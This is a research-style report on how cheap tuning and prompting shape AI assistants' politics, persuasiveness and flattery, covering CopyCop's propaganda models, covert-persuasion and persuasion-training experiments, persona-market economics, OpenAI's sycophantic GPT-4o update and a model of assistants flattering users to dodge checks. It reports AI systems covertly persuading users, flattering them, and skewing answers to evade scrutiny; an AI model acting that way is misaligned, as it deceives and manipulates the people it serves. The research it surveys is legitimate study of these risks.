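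The team collected about 250,000 statements by 447 politicians and placed the politicians on the spectrum according to which bills they had sponsored together. They used GPT-4o to turn many of the statements into nearly 22,000 pairs of questions and first-person answers. They also added other exercises, such as ranking five statements by how well they fit a position. The team trained LoRA adapters for three small models on a single 16 GB GPU. Each model first learned a broad left, right or centre position, and the left and right models then learned the finer positions.

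The tests included political questionnaires and simulated decisions on 1,000 bills in Congress. Fine-tuning made the models much better at expressing the five positions, while naming the position in the prompt added little. The models had 2.7 to 8 billion parameters and were already old by 2025. A current model would probably follow a detailed political prompt better. Still, the result fits Grok's uneven movement in July 2025. A prompt can produce a vaguely conservative chatbot, but training is probably the better way to make one agree with a single faction on every issue.

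### Which stage of training produces the politics?

A small developer can't repeat pretraining, so cheap ideological tuning works only if later training can override what the model learned from the web. The experiments with RightWingGPT and the five American positions suggest that it can. It is less clear how much each stage contributes to the politics of an ordinary assistant. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) attribute any consistency in a model's positions to a combination of the network's learned structure, its training data and alignment procedures such as preference tuning.

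They also placed 43 models on the same political scales as American legislators, judges and voters by asking the models to vote on 1,221 bills, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions. Many models seemed moderate overall because strongly liberal positions on some issues cancelled out strongly conservative ones on others. Someone who retrains a model and checks only its average score could therefore miss large changes on individual issues.

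Some research attributes more of a model's political stance to pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in open models' training data and those the models express, across eight policy issues. Pretraining data also contained 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned text as post-training data. However, a correlation over so few issues can't show which training stage caused the models' stances, and a model may learn more from a small amount of text late in training than from a large amount early on.

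A model's politics are also hard to measure before post-training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) notes that chat models often lean further left than their base models, but that base models often write incoherent text or ignore the question. Such answers could hide a bias that the base model already had. If post-training does add a lean, it may be unintentional, since the people who rate answers may follow the norms around them or guess what their employer wants.

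Both stages could matter if pretraining teaches a model many political views and post-training determines which of them it expresses. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) offers some support for this. It compares features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal state, between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Five features that seemed to correspond to partisan talking points were occasionally active in the base model but inactive on all 84 prompts in the tuned version. The labels are loose, since one "partisan" feature also responded to questions about healthy breakfasts and car buying. But the paper argues more broadly that alignment training leaves partisan structure in place beneath neutral answers. If so, a later developer only has to bring out an ideology the model has already learned, which would help explain why a few hundred examples were enough for Rozado.

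### A covert network with its own models

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian influence network that publishes fake news sites. It uses its models to write articles, not to chat with users, so it hasn't made an assistant in the usual sense, but its methods would also work for one. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 sites set up in 2025 by September. The security company believes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

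Recorded Future's researchers saw several direct signs that the network used language models. Some articles still contained text added by the model that had rewritten them, including a mention of a January 2023 knowledge cutoff. A website tied to Dougan had a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with models on one's own server. An interview he gave to French television showed a script on screen that used Ollama, which runs models locally. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he complained that existing models had a Western bias, mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning.

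Recorded Future inferred which models CopyCop used. It looked for uncensored Llama models with roughly the right cutoff date and named the two most popular, Dolphin and Lexi, both based on Llama 3 8B. Other developers had already removed most of these models' refusals and published them for free, so they are plausible candidates, but their popularity is weak evidence that CopyCop used them. Dougan's request to TASS also doesn't show that he ever completed a fine-tuning run. The claim that the GRU paid for servers comes from the Washington Post and the US Treasury.

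In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites and used a language model to search them for leaked instructions. It flagged 238 articles across 50 sites, though the team did not check its accuracy against human labels. One article contained a point-by-point report by the model that wrote it on how it had followed ten instructions. The instructions included rewriting the source in French, leaving out other media, condemning Macron, Zelensky and the Ukrainian army, and speaking well of Putin. According to the report, the original text didn't mention the French economy, but the model had worked in a subtle criticism anyway.

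The rest of the collection fits these instructions. About 11% of sentences in an average CopyCop article contained quotations, compared with 32% in articles from the French press, and the CopyCop articles were more negative and subjective. So the slant seems to come at least partly from written instructions, as it did with Grok. CopyCop may not have needed to train anything, as long as it had a model that would follow them.

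Icard and colleagues also tested Recorded Future's guess about the models. Their method relies on a language model's tendency to change machine-written text less than human-written text when rewriting it. Dolphin, Lexi and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B all changed the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper articles. But so did two models from the Mistral family, and the difference was largest for Mistral itself. These results support the idea that CopyCop used Llama 3, but they don't rule out Mistral or identify a particular version. The test averaged 95.5 GPU-hours per model. At $1.30 an hour, that is about $124, two and a half times the estimated price of training a persona.

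Using small, altered models had drawbacks for CopyCop too. Recorded Future suggests that removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. Some of the leaked text shows models failing to produce the format the operators wanted, and a better model might have left fewer such traces.

Smaller groups can copy the approach. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that individuals can produce persona-driven propaganda using small models on ordinary hardware, although the consistency of the personas may make them easier to detect. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) describes the analyst Sarah Womer's discovery of an early-stage project to build a model that promotes Nazi ideology. The project may never produce a working model, but a small budget is no longer much of an obstacle.

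### Openly partisan and local assistants

There are also good reasons to give an assistant a point of view. Researchers and AI companies expect political campaigns to create chatbots that voters can question, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A voter who opens a candidate's chatbot knows that it favors that candidate, as a campaign leaflet would. The social network Gab already has its own assistant, Arya. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports that the Washington Post tested Arya for political bias alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Party models can also be useful for research, as in the Flemish experiment, where a neutral model would have made a poor negotiator.

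Rozado himself objected to partisan assistants. He argued that AI systems should stay neutral on questions of value and should not claim neutrality while taking sides. An openly partisan chatbot violates only the first principle. Being open about bias seems more important for a tool that people choose knowingly, while neutrality matters more for a general assistant that people also use for homework and email. CopyCop violates both principles because it presents its sites as independent local newspapers.

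Cheap tuning can also help communities whose languages and customs the large companies have neglected. For example, developers used DPO for this purpose in Jais 2, an Arabic-centred family of models. A smaller community could start from an open-weight model and write its own description of a polite or sensible answer, instead of accepting the preferences of contractors in another country. But members of the community may disagree, and the few people who write the description decide for everyone else. The technology that makes such tuning affordable also helped CopyCop, which added sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili in 2025.

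### Making a persona and reaching an audience

Cheap text does little by itself, as CopyCop's sites show. When Recorded Future examined 35 sites that CopyCop had created for American readers, only six had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news. The AI articles mostly made the sites look like real newspapers, so that a fabricated story on them would seem more credible.

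CopyCop depended on pro-Russian influencers with existing followers to share its deepfakes and fake interviews. Recorded Future considers the network's impact significant and reports that its stories regularly get high engagement. A newcomer with the same models but no such allies would probably get very little attention.

Political questions to chatbots are also concentrated on a few services. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, based on the marketing company's own panel data, estimates that 70% to 85% of the people who asked AI models about Republicans, Democrats or the midterms did so on ChatGPT, with Gemini second. But in an October 2026 Pew survey, only 8% of Americans said they use chatbots for election information. Neither figure measures whether these conversations change votes.

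Now that customisation is cheap, many more people can therefore make a partisan assistant, but far fewer can influence a large audience with one. Rozado would still have had to find users for RightWingGPT, whereas xAI already had users for Grok, and most people who used Grok on X had no reason to know that its instructions had changed.

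## Does cheap tuning make assistants more persuasive?

Tuning can make a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, at least among people who have agreed to talk with it. An instruction in the prompt can increase persuasiveness almost as much and costs nothing. But when a chatbot argued covertly with its users during eight weeks of everyday use, their opinions hardly changed.

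### How the Levers study measured persuasion

The main evidence on tuning comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments with adults in the UK, run between December 2024 and May 2025. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, so the paper counts 76,977 participants.

Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and then rated it again. The model had instructions to persuade them of a particular position. The statements covered 707 issues across the experiments. A model's effect is the average difference between the final ratings of people who talked to it and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 8 points means that the people who talked to the model ended up 8 points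 closer to its position.

A typical conversation had seven turns and took nine minutes. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

### Two kinds of persuasion training

The team tried to make two open-weight models more persuasive, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. One method was to train them to imitate the replies in about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised their persuasive effect by only 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

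The other method used a reward model that predicts changes of opinion instead of preferences. Hackenburg and colleagues made it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 further conversations whose effect on the participant they had measured. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. The persuading model's weights stayed the same.

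Imitation may have failed because a conversation can succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's replies, such as when the participant was easy to convince. The reward model had more data and could also learn from conversations that changed nobody's mind. Neither method is the DPO recipe that Maiya and colleagues used for personas, so these results don't show whether a $49 persona would be more persuasive than the model it came from.

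When the reward model chose its replies, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score rose from 5.93 points to 8.97. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 8.55 in the same experiment, a difference well within the margin of error. A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a laptop, where no company can refuse a request or close an account. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even people with limited computing power could train and run highly persuasive models.

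I think that's right about the computing, but the small model's result also depended on GPT-4o. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Llama also started from a low base, because the team had given it only a generic round of tuning on 100,000 conversations. The same selection method added just 0.63 points to commercial models with extensive post-training, so a well-tuned small model might start higher and gain less. The August 2024 GPT-4o was also soon out of date, as the March 2025 version reached 11.76 points with no persuasion training.

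### Prompts, size and personal data

The table compares the two training methods with other ways of making a model more persuasive. The starting effects differ because the team tested each change on a different set of models.

| Change | Starting effect, points | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | about 8 | 0.26, not significant |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 7.3 | 2.32 |
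| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.8 | 3.50 |
| Ten times the pretraining compute (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.43 |

A prompt asking the model to present a lot of facts and evidence made it more persuasive than a basic prompt that told it to be as persuasive as possible. The gain was about as large as that from the reward model, which took tens of thousands of human conversations to build. Prompts based on psychological theories did worse. Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, were less persuasive than models given the basic prompt.

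Model size increased persuasion less than post-training did. A line fitted across all the models shows a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but among models that companies had post-trained themselves, there was no reliable link between size and persuasion. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet they differed by more than 3.19 points, the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. This is encouraging for developers who can't afford a very large model, although OpenAI's post-training was also expensive.

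Personal data had the smallest effect. Some models received the participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and others also received facts such as age, education and party. No form of personalization added more than one point. A newcomer without data on its users therefore seems to lose little persuasiveness, at least in a single conversation. The experiments provide little evidence about assistants that have talked with the same person for years.

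### More claims, less accuracy

The more persuasive methods usually led a model to make more factual claims. Across prompts, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. When the prompt asked for facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

The reward model led the open models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the reward model's 2.32 points, so it must also have selected better claims or better ways of putting them.

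The team had a version of GPT-4o with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84 on a sample of messages). 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share often fell as persuasion rose. Selection by the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The prompt asking for facts had a much larger effect on the two most persuasive models, lowering accuracy from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o and by 10 to 14 points for GPT-4.5.

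False claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. When told to make things up, the larger Llama made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Imitation training made the open models 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. A model can therefore be both persuasive and accurate in principle, but a developer who rewards only persuasion has no reason to expect accuracy.

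Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the result of combining the best model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, whose actual effect averaged 15.9 points. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

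These figures come from the version accepted by *Science*. They differ slightly from those in the July 2025 preprint of the same title by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), which reports 22.1 claims and 29.7% inaccurate. The effect of the best combination on people who initially disagreed fell from 26.5 points in the preprint to 26.1 in the accepted version. The accepted version still describes this effect as 74.3% above the average of 15.2, which fits the older figure, so either the 26.1 or the 74.3% may be a mistake. The main results on training, prompts, size and personalisation are the same in both versions.

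### Against debaters and canvassers

Even without persuasion training, more recent commercial models can out-argue experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had several of them compete against people, again on British policy questions. The models followed a prompt to provide information. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

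| Human persuaders | Their effect, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap slightly, but the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

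Speed and length explain much of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The result therefore applies to text chat, where people accept long messages that arrive all at once, but it might not hold in speech.

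Listeners' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. But accuracy varied a lot between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. This again suggests that models can persuade people without misleading them, but also that misleading people wouldn't make a model less persuasive.

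The AI also outperformed humans when real money was involved. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude increased them by 21.3 pence.

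Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, people had signed up for a conversation and the model could argue throughout. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot app with web search and voice input, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the app, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

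For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the chatbot that followed a secret instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
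|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The 1-point change could easily be zero, although the broader measure of attitude found a small effect that was just about statistically significant.

One reason for the small effect is that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money, but after five weeks only a third of the users whose assistant had the secret instruction had encountered an argument about it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of these users still never saw basic income mentioned.

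The arguments that did appear were also weak. Sentences that mentioned basic income totalled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings encountered more than twice as many arguments as users with the fewest openings, but their opinions did not change more.

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as fast as those in the British experiments, about 3 of the 21 points would remain after several months. But timing probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Among users who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

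Even in this restrained campaign, users whose chatbot had the secret instruction were more likely to find it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The differences were small, and they didn't clearly send fewer messages during the experiment. A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but that would make the campaign easier to notice.

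The experiment doesn't rule out stronger covert persuasion. The chatbot relied on a system prompt and had no persuasion training, and the researchers tested only one issue. They expect smaller effects on more polarised subjects, but think an assistant drawing on biased sources might have larger ones.

### From one conversation to a mass audience

It would be a mistake to conclude that anyone with a laptop can now change public opinion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Training and prompts mostly affect acceptance. A simple way to combine the two is:

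average change in opinion = share of people who have the conversation × average change among those people

If an open conversation moves support by 21 points, about one user in 20 would need to have one to match the 1 point from covert persuasion. Participants in these experiments were paid, and it may be harder to get people to start such a conversation without payment. Most participants in the Levers study kept going after the two turns required to collect their fee, so people don't necessarily find these conversations unpleasant. But Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. People who raise politics themselves also tend to be the most engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

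Another obstacle is getting the data for a reward model, which would cost roughly $113,000 by the earlier estimate. The Levers team didn't publish its raw conversations, to protect participants' privacy. The lack of data hinders only people who want to train for persuasion, since a prompt achieved a similar gain without new data. It would also matter less if someone published a good reward model.

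The cost of finding an audience is harder to avoid, and cheaper training doesn't reduce it. CopyCop had to rely on friendly influencers to reach their followers. Suppose a newcomer spends $20,000 on advertising to attract 10,000 users, and 5% of them agree to an open conversation about a policy. With a 21-point effect, those 500 conversations would change about 105 people's answers, at $190 each. If the effect faded as it did in the British experiments, only about 15 of those changes would last several months. A platform that already has 10 million users and gets the same response would change 105,000 answers without paying for advertising.

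## Will the market supply more flattering and more partisan assistants?

Cheaper tuning will probably bring many more assistants that are flattering or partisan, most of them with few users. The big general assistants are less likely to become steadily more flattering, because the average user seems to want about as much flattery as they already provide. People who want more than average are more likely to be affected, since a maker can now afford to serve a very small group.

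### How many personas can a market support?

Economists often study variety with a model that Steven Salop published in 1979. All possible personas lie on a circle, and users are spread evenly around it, each at their ideal persona. A user pays the price of an assistant and gets less value from it the further it is from that ideal. The model has three parameters: the number of users, L; the value a user loses per unit of distance, t; and the fixed cost of offering a variant, F.

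Gu and Wenzel (2026), in *Product differentiation, economies of scale and entry*, work through a version of this model. With N evenly spaced variants, each serves L/N users. A variant that raises its price loses L/t users for every dollar, because people near the boundary with a neighbour switch. The most profitable price balances the extra income against this loss, and it exceeds the cost of serving a user by t/N. Each variant therefore earns (L/N) × (t/N), or tL/N². New variants keep arriving until these earnings only just cover F, which gives

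N = √(tL / F)

markup = t / N = √(tF / L)

Suppose there are five million users and t is $10. The table uses three fixed costs based on earlier estimates: a $500,000 contract for human judgments, a cheap training run followed by $5,000 of human testing, and the same training run with no testing.

| Fixed cost of a variant | Number of variants | Markup per user | Users per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
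| $500,000 | 10 | $1.00 | 500,000 |
| $5,000 | 100 | 10 cents | 50,000 |
| $50 | 1,000 | 1 cent | 5,000 |

When F falls 100-fold, the market supports ten times as many variants, each with a tenth of the markup. The number of variants grows more slowly than F falls because each new one takes users from its neighbours and pushes prices down. Users gain from both the lower markups and the closer matches, with the average cost of a poor match, t/4N, falling from 25 cents to 2.5 cents.

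The last row is less reassuring. Testing is now almost the whole fixed cost for a maker who tests properly, so even free training would hardly change the number of variants. But a maker who skips testing can survive with a tenth as many users, so the market favours skipping it unless users can tell a tested persona from an untested one.

Free entry also produces twice as many variants as would be best overall. Most of a newcomer's users come from similar variants that suited them almost as well, so the newcomer earns more than the value it adds. The textbook chapter *The Circle Model* explains that this happens because prices depend on the user farthest from any variant, while the benefit of variety depends on the average user. Cheaper tuning reduces this waste, in the example from 25 cents per user to 2.5 cents.

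Gu and Wenzel's own addition is economies of scale, which matter for assistants because a busy GPU costs less per reply than an idle one. If each extra user lowers a variant's cost per user by g, then

N = √(L(t − gL) / F)

If gL is one eighth of t, the market supports about 6% fewer variants than before. But this smaller number is now 2.6 times the best number, because splitting users among many makers raises the cost of serving all of them.

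In the model, everyone knows about every variant, which leaves out the difficulty of finding users. A newcomer who earns 10 cents per user can't afford to spend $2 on advertising to attract each one. The number of personas could therefore grow tenfold while most people stay with the assistant they already have. Makers who publish a persona as a hobby don't need to recover their costs, so there may be far more variants than the formula predicts, many with hardly any users.

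### What newspapers suggest about partisan assistants

A circle has no extremes, so we can't use Salop's model to predict whether competition pushes assistants toward them. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) studied that question for newspapers in *The Market for News*. They assumed that readers enjoy news that fits their beliefs but dislike heavy slanting. In their model, newspapers slant only by leaving out facts. For example, if unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one paper can write about fears of a recession and another about a coming recovery, without either printing anything false.

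On a scale where 0 is what the facts support and 1 is what a reader believes, a reader who cares equally about accuracy and confirmation would most like a report at 0.5. If all readers share this belief, a newspaper without competitors prints a report at 0.5. Two competing newspapers also print reports at 0.5, but they charge less.

The result is different when readers' beliefs range from −1 to 1. A single newspaper that wants all of them as customers takes a position at 0. Two rivals take positions at −0.75 and 0.75, which are more extreme than even the readers at −1 and 1 want. Those readers would prefer −0.5 and 0.5. The rivals stay this far apart because few readers will then switch papers for a small discount, which protects both papers' prices.

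So competition doesn't necessarily produce neutral assistants. But the extreme result depends on prices, and many people use assistants for free. Without prices, the two newspapers in the economic model would compete only to attract more readers, and both would move toward the middle.

A sycophantic assistant can also agree with a conservative and a socialist at the same time, whereas a newspaper prints the same edition for everyone, much as xAI changed Grok's instructions for everyone on X. The closest case in the 2005 paper is a single owner with two newspapers. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that such an owner would cater to different tastes but would have no reason to slant either paper beyond the views of the most extreme readers.

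This flexibility weakens one of the protections in the newspaper market. In the model, a conscientious reader who buys both papers can recover all the facts, because the left-wing paper prints what the right-wing paper leaves out. If both papers slant the same way, the second adds little, and the reader learns only what the less slanted one prints. Two sycophantic assistants slant the same way whenever a user reveals the same opinion to both. A second chatbot is therefore a poor check on the first, unless the user asks without revealing the answer they hope for.

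Politics may also matter too little to most users to divide the market. People choose an assistant mainly for other reasons, and even in an election season well under 1% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. In Salop's formula, weak political preferences mean a small t. If a poor political match costs users 10 cents instead of $10, the market in the second row of the table supports 10 political variants instead of 100.

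The leading assistants have not clearly moved apart the way the two newspapers do. All six assistants in the Swedish writing test were closest to the same party. The American test did split Grok from GPT, but it forced them to name a candidate. Openly partisan assistants will probably multiply in niche markets, where supporters of a cause seek them out, while general assistants have good commercial reasons not to annoy half their users.

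### How OpenAI released a flatterer

Flattery is harder for competition to remove than partisanship, because nearly everyone likes to hear that they are right. Similarly, when all readers share a belief, rival newspapers all cater to it. A failure at OpenAI in April 2025 shows how an assistant can become flattering without anyone intending it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

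The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

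Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is mixed evidence about what people want. Users liked the flattering version in the trial, and their ratings had helped produce it, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it to everyone. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, and someone who enjoys one compliment may grow suspicious after many. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of users who objected, so the complaints could have come from most users or from a vocal few.

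The OpenAI episode shows that too much flattery can hurt a large company, at least when the flattery is obvious and the press is paying attention. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's personality block a release. A hobbyist who spends $49 on a training run has little reputation to protect and no release process to which such checks could be added.

### Do users want more flattery?

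Experiments measure demand better, but two seem to disagree. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people trust and prefer assistants that take their side. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people slightly prefer an ordinary assistant to a more sycophantic one.

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

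The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got the endorsing chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users return to chatbots that flatter them despite the harm.

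Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. The decisions included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot for up to four minutes, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

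Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, their choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the conversation narrowed this gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

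With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the narrowing almost disappeared. The extra flattery therefore cancelled nearly all the benefit of the advice, but it did not leave people further apart than they would have been with no chatbot.

Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later conversation, compared with an average of about 65%. This difference is small and only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that people dislike extra flattery. It is much better evidence that they don't strongly want it, because the margin of error leaves almost no room for a rise in demand. The model mattered more to participants, who were about 5 points more likely to choose GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

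To see how sycophantic the models on the market were, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them were sycophantic, but less so than the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. They found no significant upward trend since 2024. The test covered only standard models answering questions about economic decisions, so its results may not apply to companion apps or custom personas. A comparison of models on sale today could also miss a short-lived product such as the April 2025 update.

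### What could reconcile the two studies

The most likely explanation is that the studies compared different things.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conflicts with other people | 30 mostly economic decisions |
| Chatbots compared | One that endorses the user and one that disapproves | An ordinary one and a more sycophantic one |
| Group without a chatbot | No | Yes |
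| Measure of demand | Whether people said they would return | A choice of chatbot that took effect for some participants |
| Result | 13% higher for the endorsing chatbot | 1.5 points lower for the more sycophantic chatbot |

People can prefer support to disapproval and still not want more support than they already get. On a flattery scale from 0 to 10, a disapproving chatbot might score 2, today's ordinary assistants 6 and a very sycophantic one 9. If the average user's ideal is close to 6, moving from 2 to 6 makes the assistant more popular, and moving from 6 to 9 makes it less so. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that companies may already have found the level most users like.

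Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. They had tried neutral answers, but people often took these as approval. Their results therefore show that an assistant would probably lose some users by opposing them outright, but not that it would lose users by being a little more critical than it is now.

The subject probably matters too. A forecast has little to do with a person's character, and an assistant can improve it by supplying a forgotten fact. In a quarrel with a friend, the user's own conduct is in question, so approval matters more to them. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm in matters closer to a person's identity. Their result is reassuring about ordinary advice, but it doesn't refute the findings about personal conflicts.

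Conlon and Schwardmann also propose that people learn to discount the flattery they expect. Someone who knows an assistant tends to agree can ignore part of the agreement and still learn from the facts. In line with this, the chatbot brought choices closer together among people who use AI at least weekly than among those who use it less. If this is right, a custom persona could be riskier than a familiar assistant, because a user who expects ordinary flattery won't discount enough for a persona that flatters much more.

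A warning would probably not be enough to correct this. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but the replies influenced both groups about equally. Participants also often described sycophantic chatbots as objective or fair.

### Flattery as a way to avoid checks

A company may have a reason to make its assistant agree with users even if they never reward agreement. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) derive this from how people check answers.

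In their model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is, but the assistant may be less reliable on the subject a user cares about. The user can't observe this and has to judge it from the answers. Suppose she expects a repair to cost $1,000, and the assistant's evidence points to $2,000. A very reliable assistant might give that evidence 90% of the weight and answer $1,900. A less reliable one should give it perhaps 50% and answer $1,500.

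Bold answers are a sign of reliability, so a company that wants a weak assistant to look strong should exaggerate its answers. If the user never checks, the company does best by multiplying the gap between each answer and what she expects by √(0.9/0.5), or about 1.34, so the assistant would answer about $1,670. Checking every answer at the same rate reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

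However, people tend to accept an answer that matches their expectations and look more closely at one that surprises them. A check hurts a less reliable assistant, because its answers are further from the truth on average. If surprising answers get enough extra scrutiny, the company does better by moving some answers toward what the user already believes. In the example, the assistant might answer $1,300, which she is less likely to look up.

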